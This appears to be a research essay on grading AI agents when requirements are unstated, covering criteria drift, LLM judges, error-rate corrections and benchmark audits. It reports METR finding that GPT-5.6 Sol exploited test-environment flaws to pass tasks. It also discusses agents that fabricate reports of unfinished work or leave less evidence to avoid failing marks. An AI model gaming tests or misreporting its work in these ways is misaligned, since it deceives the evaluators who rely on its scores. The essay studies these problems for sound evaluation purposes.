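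The system was tested on SpreadsheetBench v2, with answers from GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5. Rubrics that a model wrote from the request and the original workbook passed 42.6% of the wrong answers. The system's rubrics passed 29.5% and, unlike the simpler rubrics, failed none of the answers that the benchmark accepted. The system had an advantage in this comparison because it was also given the changes made in the reference solution.

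The researchers had AI agents audit 19 rubrics that the system had revised after comparing attempts by the three models. The auditors found errors in the reference solutions for 11 of those tasks. They judged that 11 of the revisions improved the rubric and four made it worse, including cases where the new rubric accepted a mistake that all three models had made. The method can also miss a precaution that every agent skipped, as can the diagrams that Sahoo and colleagues built from passing runs.

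Making a rubric consistent can remove expert judgement from it. *FinProBench* (2026) describes rubrics for financial work, derived from documents that professionals produced. Each criterion must have a definite scoring rule, and two evaluators test each criterion by scoring the same document. The designers reword or remove criteria that the evaluators often disagree on. This makes the scores more repeatable, but it would probably remove anything like the archivist's sense of which drafts people will want back. The designers also check that every explicit requirement in the request has a criterion. They can't do this for unstated requirements, because there is no list of them.

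As with checkpoints, a point total can hide a serious omission. In *FinProBench*, about half of the criteria are meant to be worth one point, 30% two points and 20% three or more. Suppose a rubric has five criteria worth one point, three worth two and two worth three. A report that fails one of the most important criteria can still score 14 out of 17, or 82%, though an expert might refuse to send it to a client.

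Even a good rubric depends on the judge following it. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) tested this on 1,000 conversations from HealthBench, a medical benchmark, by reversing the meaning of the criteria. A judge that followed the criteria should have reversed its verdict each time, but Gemma did so in only 16.8% of cases and LLaMA in 32.2%. The small model that rewrote the criteria may have reversed some of them incorrectly, and stronger judges may do better. An evaluator could easily run the same check on their own judge.

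### Criteria that change during grading

People often find out what they require only when they see work that lacks it. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) named this "criteria drift". They watched nine practitioners set up a grader for a program that extracted names from tweets. The participants needed criteria to grade the program's output, but they worked out those criteria by grading it.

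Some participants added a criterion when they met a new kind of error, and others reinterpreted an existing one. Two of them at first rejected any output that contained something other than a proper noun. After seeing how much the outputs varied, they decided it was enough for most entries to be proper nouns.

Participants could also agree on a criterion but interpret it differently. All of them wanted no hashtags in the output, but one wanted the program to ignore "#Nike" altogether, while another wanted it to extract "Nike" without the symbol. The software wrote the same check for both, and it suited only the second.

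Adding a criterion and relaxing one affect a grader's fairness differently. An administrator who sees an agent delete a file that a colleague has open may add a rule against it, which she would have agreed to earlier if asked. But if she starts to think of the backup check as optional after watching ten agents skip it, she has lowered her standard to suit them. Shankar and colleagues doubt that criteria ever settle completely, because new outputs keep raising questions, as new cases do in court.

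*Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues, 2024) collected evaluation criteria from five dietitians, five mathematics teachers, ten lay users and five language models. Each wrote criteria after reading a request, then revised them after reading three answers from models. Seeing the answers helped the experts catch errors. For example, one dietitian read an answer that recommended potentially harmful diets and added a rule against two of them.

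Other new criteria seem to have come from whatever the answers contained. After one answer began by calling a breakfast cereal a poor choice, a dietitian required answers to say straight away whether a product was a good choice. Szymanski and colleagues ask whether such changes are drift or overfitting, where the criteria fit these particular answers too closely. The language models were the most prone to this, writing criteria about what was in the answers and none about what was missing.

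Reading answers may also distract experts from a missing step. Before the dietitians saw any answers, they wrote an average of 2.6 criteria about asking the patient follow-up questions. Afterwards, they added or revised an average of only 0.6. Szymanski and colleagues suggest that concrete answers can narrow people's attention, though the dietitians may have felt that their first criteria were enough. An evaluator can guard against this narrowing by collecting criteria before the experts see any work and keeping them separate from those added later.

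An expert can judge the same work differently at different times. In *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025) had 63 researchers rate the same research idea twice, typically about three weeks apart. The reliability of the overall ratings was 0.59, where 1 would mean that everyone gave the same rating both times. One person's rating would have to change by 4.4 points out of 10 to be confident that the change was more than noise.

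The weight the researchers gave to originality, feasibility and other qualities stayed much the same. They seem to have known what they valued but applied those values inconsistently. Zhang and colleagues also tuned an AI system to pick ideas that matched the first set of ratings. Its apparent improvement in the second round disappeared once the team adjusted for the change in how people rated the repeated idea. Research ideas are harder to judge than a folder of deleted files, so an administrator judging the files might well be more consistent.

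### Letting the judge abstain

Judges also go wrong when they have to give a verdict without enough evidence. Qin, Yin and Wang (2026), in *Grounded Checklist Partial Credit for Agent Skill Trajectories*, let a model judge answer "yes", "no" or "abstain" to each item on a checklist. The judge may rely only on tool results and file contents shown in the transcript. An agent's claim that it finished a step doesn't count. The score leaves out the items on which the judge abstained:

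score = yes ÷ (yes + no)

If the judge answers "yes" to five of nine items, "no" to one and abstains on three, the run scores 5/6, or 83%. Qin and colleagues separately report the share of items the judge could decide, here six out of nine. Without that figure, an agent can gain by leaving less evidence. For example, an agent gets a "no" if it opens the report it wrote and the transcript shows an error, but the judge may have to abstain if the agent never opens the report.

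The evidence that this works is modest. On SkillsBench, a benchmark of tasks that use tools, the checklist score ranked a passing run above a failing one 68.9% of the time, compared with 61.9% for a single overall rating by the same judge. The difference was just short of statistical significance. On SWE-bench Verified, the judge abstained on 42.1% of items, and in 58 of 74 pairs the passing and failing runs got the same score.

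People had similar trouble telling passing runs from failing ones by reading transcripts. Five annotators who rated 96 runs without seeing the official results gave the passing ones an average of 8.86 out of 10 and the failing ones 7.88. Their agreement about overall progress was moderate, at 0.466 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. They agreed on all 12 individual items that two of them had rated. Short, specific questions may be easier to agree on, but this sample is too small to be sure.

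A judge has to be careful about abstaining when the question is whether an agent skipped a step. If the transcript records every command and the agent never looked for backups, the judge has enough evidence to answer "no" to whether it looked for them. The judge should abstain on whether the backups were readable if nothing in the transcript shows their contents.

With Qin and colleagues' method, however, the checklist would cover backups only if the request mentioned them. They make the model that writes the checklist attach an exact quotation from the request to every item, so that it doesn't invent requirements. This keeps out private habits, but it also makes most tacit steps hard to include. An expert could add those steps, noting who expects each one and why.

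### Can the disagreement be reported?

Experts disagree, change their minds and have personal habits, so a critic can fairly ask why their acceptance should decide what is correct. The same code from an agent might pass with one maintainer and fail with another.

Defenders of the proposal can reply that disagreement among experts is measurable, as METR's 68% and GDPval's 71% show. A test that enforces one developer's choice gives the same verdict every time, which hides the fact that another developer would have chosen differently. An evaluator could also report that three of four administrators accepted a run, instead of turning their votes into a pass.

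Expert judgement works better for comparing agents with people than for judging a single run. If the same maintainers review both kinds of work without knowing which is which, their strictness affects both, so a large difference in rejection rates is still informative. But one maintainer's rejection is weak evidence against a change when maintainers also reject a third of merged human work.

Agreement among experts doesn't prove that a requirement is justified, since they may share a habit. A lone objection can also be right, as when one of four administrators rejects a deletion because only she opened a backup and found it unreadable. Reporting a three-to-one vote would give her discovery the same weight as a preference about file names.

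Evaluators therefore need the experts' reasons as well as their votes, and should collect both before the experts confer. If one expert names a loss that the others missed, they can reconsider. A requirement that nobody can justify, like the archivist's, may still be sound but hard to explain. An evaluator can test the archivist's requirement by checking whether people later ask for the drafts she would have kept.

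What an expert accepts can also differ from what the requester wanted. In the study by Szymanski and colleagues, dietitians set limits on added sugar, while lay users cared whether they could afford the food and follow the advice. One dietitian wanted answers to avoid the term "glycemic index" (a measure of how quickly a food raises blood sugar), though some patients might want to know it. Dietitians are better judges of whether a diet is safe, but they have to learn from the patient what the patient can afford.

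## What a score measures when the criterion is partly unstated

A company choosing an agent is more likely to see its benchmark score than its transcripts. If the agent passed 66% of the tasks, the company will want to treat that figure as a measure of how well the agent does such work. Whether it can do so depends on the benchmark's construct validity, which *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) defines as the degree to which a score provides evidence for claims about what the designers wanted to measure. For that study, 29 experts reviewed 445 papers that introduced language-model benchmarks, and only 53.4% of the papers presented any evidence of construct validity.

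Bean and colleagues advise benchmark designers to measure only the ability they care about. About a fifth of the benchmarks they reviewed require answers in a particular format, and a model can solve the problem but get the format wrong. An unstated requirement causes a similar problem, except that the agent hasn't been told about it.

### Skill, inference and luck

An agent that passes a task with a hidden requirement has done the work and also met the requirement, perhaps by good judgement and perhaps because it shares the author's habits. Suppose it can do the work itself on a share *a* of tasks, a share *h* of the tasks have a hidden requirement, and it meets such requirements with probability *g*. If these are independent, then

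score = *a*(1 − *h*) + *a* × *h* × *g*

When some requirements are hidden, an agent that is worse at the work can get a higher score. Suppose a quarter of the tasks have a hidden requirement. An agent that can do the work on 80% of tasks but meets only 30% of the hidden requirements scores 60% + 6% = 66%. An agent that can do the work on 70% of tasks and meets 90% of the hidden requirements scores 52.5% + 15.75%, or about 68%.

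An agent that meets unstated requirements deserves credit if they were precautions, such as checking for backups. If they were the exact wording of error messages, the agent has only guessed well. El Filali and Bedar argue that when a request omits something the grader assumes, the evaluation reflects "implicit guesswork or evaluator assumptions" and no longer measures capability. Their argument holds for the error messages but is too broad for the backups, since working out what a user would mind losing is a capability.

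An agent may also remember the requirement, as GPT-5.2 did with Django's `edit_only` parameter. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (Aggarwal and Hu, 2026) suggests separating recall from inference by asking models to supply unstated details from the bug report, with and without the project's code, and by comparing models released at different times. It also identifies four tasks whose tests seem to require an arbitrary choice, such as a particular list order, yet nearly all the leading agents pass them. Models trained on public code presumably pick up many habits of the people who write its tests.

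### Working back to the true success rate

Let *s* be the true success rate, *m* the share of correct runs that the grader fails and *f* the share of incorrect runs that it passes. The observed success rate is then

observed = *s*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *s*)*f*

Suppose an agent does half of its tasks correctly, and the grader fails 10% of correct runs and passes 30% of incorrect ones. The observed rate is 45% + 15% = 60%. Someone who knows the two error rates can work backwards:

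*s* = (observed − *f*) ÷ (1 − *m* − *f*) = (0.60 − 0.30) ÷ 0.60 = 0.50

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for estimating how common a condition is from an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends it for scores that a language model assigns.

The same grader can overrate a weak agent and underrate a strong one. The two errors cancel when *s* equals *f* ÷ (*m* + *f*), which is 75% here. Below that, there are more false passes than false fails, and above it there are fewer. The errors also make progress look smaller. If the agent's true success rate improves from 50% to 90%, its observed rate rises only from 60% to 84%.

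To estimate *m* and *f*, an evaluator needs runs that people have already judged. In one of Lee and colleagues' examples, with the same error rates, it takes about 200 such runs to get an interval less than ten percentage points wide, even with unlimited test runs.

Lee and colleagues assume that the people agree about what is correct, or settle their disagreements by a fixed rule. When the criterion is unstated, settling what is correct is the hard part. The agent that deleted ten documents without looking, and happened to lose nothing, is correct by one standard and incorrect by another. Failing it adds to *m* under the first standard, and passing it adds to *f* under the second. The formula can correct for a grader's mistakes only after someone has chosen the standard.

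### How two agents change places

A grader may make different mistakes about different agents. In this example, agent A is better, but the grader passes more of agent B's incorrect runs.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| True success rate (*s*) | 60% | 50% |
| Correct runs failed (*m*) | 10% | 10% |
| Incorrect runs passed (*f*) | 10% | 40% |
| Observed success rate | 54% + 4% = 58% | 45% + 20% = 65% |

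B might write more convincing reports of work it hasn't done, or leave the database in the expected state while misinforming the customer. In a similar case on τ-bench's retail tasks, Mistral ranked above Kimi until Cao and colleagues voided the runs that broke a rule.

An evaluator who corrects both scores with the same error rates can make the comparison worse. If the evaluator uses 10% for *m* and the two agents' average of 25% for *f*, the corrected scores are 51% for A and 62% for B. B's false lead grows from seven points to eleven because the correction divides it by 0.65.

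Fiedler's *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) reports a real case of this kind, comparing two small models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5, on biology questions from the exam-style benchmark MMLU-Pro. For one judge, 1 − *m* − *f*, which is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for a useless one, was 0.09 on Gemma's answers and 0.38 on Qwen's. Applying the same correction to both models produced a confident result in the wrong direction. Fiedler recommends measuring a judge's error rates separately for each model, although this loses much of the efficiency that made a shared correction attractive. He also advises treating every corrected estimate with caution when 1 − *m* − *f* is close to zero.

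### Correcting one kind of error

An audit that removes every false pass but leaves the false fails lowers the score to *s*(1 − *m*), which is below the true rate *s*. Removing only the false fails raises it to *s* + (1 − *s*)*f*, which is above the true rate. Suppose *s* is 50% and both error rates are 20%. The observed rate is 40% + 10% = 50%, which is correct because the two kinds of error happen to cancel. The first audit would change it to 40% and the second to 60%, so each would remove real errors but leave the score wrong by ten points.

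Researchers have carried out both kinds of audit on SWE-bench Verified. Yu and colleagues strengthened the tests to catch false passes, and the scores of the 30 leading entries fell by 14.56 percentage points on average. The top entry's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, moving it from first place to fifth.

Aggarwal and Hu looked for false fails. Two language models read the request and tests for each of the 500 tasks, and for 117 of them, both judged that the tests would reject some reasonable fix. For example, one bug report describes a date-selection tool in Django that crashes when given an enormous year. The report doesn't specify what the tool should return, but the tests accept only the text "0-0-0". A language model then loosened the tests, and Aggarwal and Hu reran 2,186 previously failing patches from the top 30 entries. Of these, 61% passed. If all the patches that passed were correct,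 each entry would gain 33 to 60 tasks, or 6.6 to 12 percentage points, and 28 of the 30 would change rank.

Aggarwal and Hu call these gains upper bounds, because a looser test can also accept wrong answers. To see how much this mattered, they had the model loosen tests that neither judge had flagged, and 29% of the failed patches then passed. Most of those came from five tasks. Aggarwal and Hu inspected a few patches from each, and in four of the tasks the patches fixed the reported case but missed a related one.

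An auditor can't find the net effect by simply combining the rise of up to 12 points with the fall of 14.56, because a patch that passes the loosened tests may fail the strengthened ones. The auditor would have to apply both changes to the same runs. TestJack's 33.2% also reflects a correction in only one direction.

The changes in rank are less striking than they seem. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (2026), an audit of 254 public entries, finds too little evidence to distinguish adjacent agents on the SWE-bench leaderboard. When entries are that close, almost any change to the tests will reorder some of them.

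### Three answers for GPT-5.6 Sol

In June, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a set of software tasks, and the result changed by a factor of more than 20 depending on the definition of success. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, that it completes with a 50% success rate.

In some runs, the model got a better result by exploiting flaws in the test environment or using methods the task didn't allow. METR calls this cheating, and detected more of it in this model than in any other public model it had tested with the same kind of harness. METR calculated the model's time horizon in three ways.

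| How METR counted the cheating runs | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | over 270 hours | none given |

The rule the model broke was partly stated. METR's definition of cheating covers strategies that a task forbids, but it also contrasts cheating with solving the task "within the expected evaluation constraints". Most people would infer those constraints, since someone who asks for a program wants one that works, not one that merely passes the tests. That is a good reason to count the runs as failures when measuring how often the model does the intended task.

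The model's ability is harder to measure. Cheating on a run doesn't show that the model would have failed if it had worked honestly, so 11.3 hours may understate its ability. Counting those runs as successes credits the model with work it didn't do. Leaving them out removed all the data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative, and the upper end of the resulting interval is 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work.

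METR considers none of the three figures a robust measurement, and the highest is far beyond the range in which METR trusts its tasks. METR instead used other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had shared, and the long-term trend to conclude that the model was not significantly ahead of the state of the art. OpenAI had to approve METR's report before publication, though METR says the review didn't change its conclusions.

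The choice of rule also affects the model's ranking. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, a news article, puts the 11.3-hour figure roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos. Under the other rule, GPT-5.6 Sol would have been far ahead of Opus. METR adds that the amount of cheating can depend on the prompts and the exact wording of the tasks, so a more explicit request might have changed both the model's behaviour and the justification for failing it.

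### The work required and the part that is checked

A score can also mislead when a requirement is stated but nobody checks it. *Designing Benchmarks for Knowledge Work* (Hua, Na and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the required work product (what the work must leave for the next person or system) from the evaluated result (the part the grader examines).

One task in APEX-SWE, a software engineering benchmark, is to write a script that uploads a file of users to a storage service. Six tests check that the script runs and leaves a correctly formatted, non-empty file in the right place. Hua and colleagues wrote one script that uploaded five made-up users, one that uploaded only the first row and one that scrambled the email addresses. All three passed all six tests. When Hua and colleagues added one check that compared the uploaded rows with the original file, all three scripts failed and the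 reference solution still passed.

Hua and colleagues then read the tests for all 25 public tasks in the same part of the benchmark. In 13 of them, an agent could alter data that it should have preserved and still pass. They confirmed this for two of the tasks by running altered scripts and judged the rest from the test code. The audit shows that false passes are possible in these tasks, but it doesn't measure how often agents produce them, so it gives no estimate of *f*.

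Hua and colleagues call an unchecked requirement an evaluation gap if it comes from the task materials or from what the designers claim to measure. They call it a scope boundary if an analyst only infers it from how such work is normally done. For example, one GDPval task is to create a risk assessment tool for reviewing grants. In a real office, someone would also have to sign off on the tool and file it, but GDPval's designers never claimed to test those steps. Leaving them out limits what people can conclude from the score without making the score wrong.

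By this rule, a grader that ignores backups has a gap if the designers call their benchmark a test of safe file management, but not if they say it measures whether agents can free disk space. The rule sensibly holds designers to their claims, but Hua and colleagues count the reference solution among the task materials. Taken literally, that could turn an incidental choice in the solution, such as the administrator's list of deleted files, into a requirement that the grader should check.

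### Stating everything that counts

The most direct fix is to put every graded requirement in the request. The agent then doesn't have to guess, and an evaluator can justify a failure by pointing to a sentence. The drawback is that longer requests take time to write and may give away parts of the solution.

Stating the criterion completely is also hard. SWE-bench Pro gives agents a problem description, a list of requirements and details of the functions they must write, but Aggarwal and Hu's judges still flagged 35% of its public tasks. They flagged 23% on SWE-bench Verified, where the request is only the bug report. The comparison is uncertain because Aggarwal and Hu had no SWE-bench Pro tasks with tests known to be fair, so they couldn't measure how often the judges were wrong there.

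A more serious objection is that stating everything removes the skill the test was meant to measure. People value an experienced administrator partly because they don't have to tell her to check for backups. If the request mentions the check, the test measures whether an agent follows instructions, and the agents in AM-Bench almost always obeyed the bans they were given. Such a test would show little about which agents would think of the check unprompted.

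A benchmark can reasonably leave a requirement unstated when it is meant to test judgement. It shouldn't hide a function name that the agent has to match, because guessing names isn't a useful skill. Designers who omit a requirement on purpose should say which skill they are testing and why a competent worker would meet the requirement without being told.

They can also state the aim and leave out the step. "Free up space without losing anything irreplaceable" makes clear what would count as a failure, but the agent still has to realise it should look for copies. But the extra words are a hint. An agent may be more careful after reading them than it would be with a real user's one-line request, which would make its score somewhat too high.

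### Testing the gap itself

Evaluators can still test whether agents infer unstated steps by giving them both a full request and one that omits some expected steps. If an agent checks for backups only when told to, it can do the check but didn't infer that it was needed. If it fails even with the full request, it may not be able to do the check.

Suppose one agent succeeds on 80% of the full requests and 55% of the shortened ones, while another succeeds on 65% and 60%. A company that writes detailed requests should choose the first agent, and one whose staff write a single line should choose the second. A test with only one kind of request would not show that the better choice depends on how detailed the requests are.

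Running each task with both the full and the shortened request doubles the number of runs. Someone also has to check that a competent worker could infer what the shortened request leaves out. Otherwise the drop in the score measures the value of information that only the requester had, as it did for AM-Bench's missing bans.

Separate scores for stated and implied requirements need only one set of runs. Bean and colleagues give similar advice for measuring any ability with several components, which 61.2% of the benchmarks in their review do. AM-Bench already reports separately whether agents finished the work and whether they obeyed the limits.

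Scoring stated and implied requirements separately means the evaluator has to classify each requirement and be ready to defend the classification. Each score is also based on fewer observations. If an agent meets half of 40 implied requirements, the margin of error is about 15 percentage points. Buyers who wanted one number will be tempted to average the two scores, which would again mix stated and implied requirements.

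### Using people to check the grader

Before release, designers can ask a second expert to attempt each task with only the request and materials the agent will get. If the expert's work is sound but the grader fails it, the grader requires something that a competent person didn't infer. The attempt also gives designers another solution to test the grader on.

A second expert won't catch every private habit of the author. If half of all competent administrators share a habit, the second expert has an even chance of sharing it too, and then the unfair requirement goes unnoticed. Three independent experts would all share it one time in eight. But three attempts at a day-long task take three days of skilled work, and experts with the same training may not be independent. Designers could reserve the extra attempts for tasks whose graders check something the request doesn't mention.

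Reading transcripts can reveal both false passes and false fails after the test. El Filali and Bedar describe manual review of runs as usually the most important part of evaluation. It also offers a way to estimate the true success rate without first finding *m* and *f*. The evaluator reads a random sample of the agent's passing runs and another of its failing runs, then calculates

*s* = observed × (share of passes that are correct) + (1 − observed) × (share of fails that are correct)

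For the agent that scored 60%, readers would find that the agent had done the task correctly in about 75% of the runs graded as passes and 12.5% of those graded as fails. The estimate is 0.60 × 0.75 + 0.40 × 0.125 = 0.50, which is the agent's true success rate. Because the samples come from the agent's own runs, a grader that is unusually lenient toward one agent doesn't distort the comparison.

The cost depends on who reads the runs. Based on Yao and colleagues' figures for three benchmarks, TestJack's full audit, which uses language models, cost about $26,000 for 2,931 passing runs, or roughly $9 each. Human experts would usually cost more. They also bring their own expectations, so they should record which requirement each incorrect run broke and where that requirement came from.

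Publishing the expected steps after the test lets outsiders do some of this checking. A Django developer who saw that the tests required "0-0-0" could object that other results were just as good. Publication doesn't correct a score by itself, and it spoils the tasks for later use, because new models may learn the steps in training. The benchmark's designers can limit the damage by publishing the steps for only a random half of the tasks. If critics find that a tenth of the published requirements are unreasonable, they can expect about the same share in the unpublished half.
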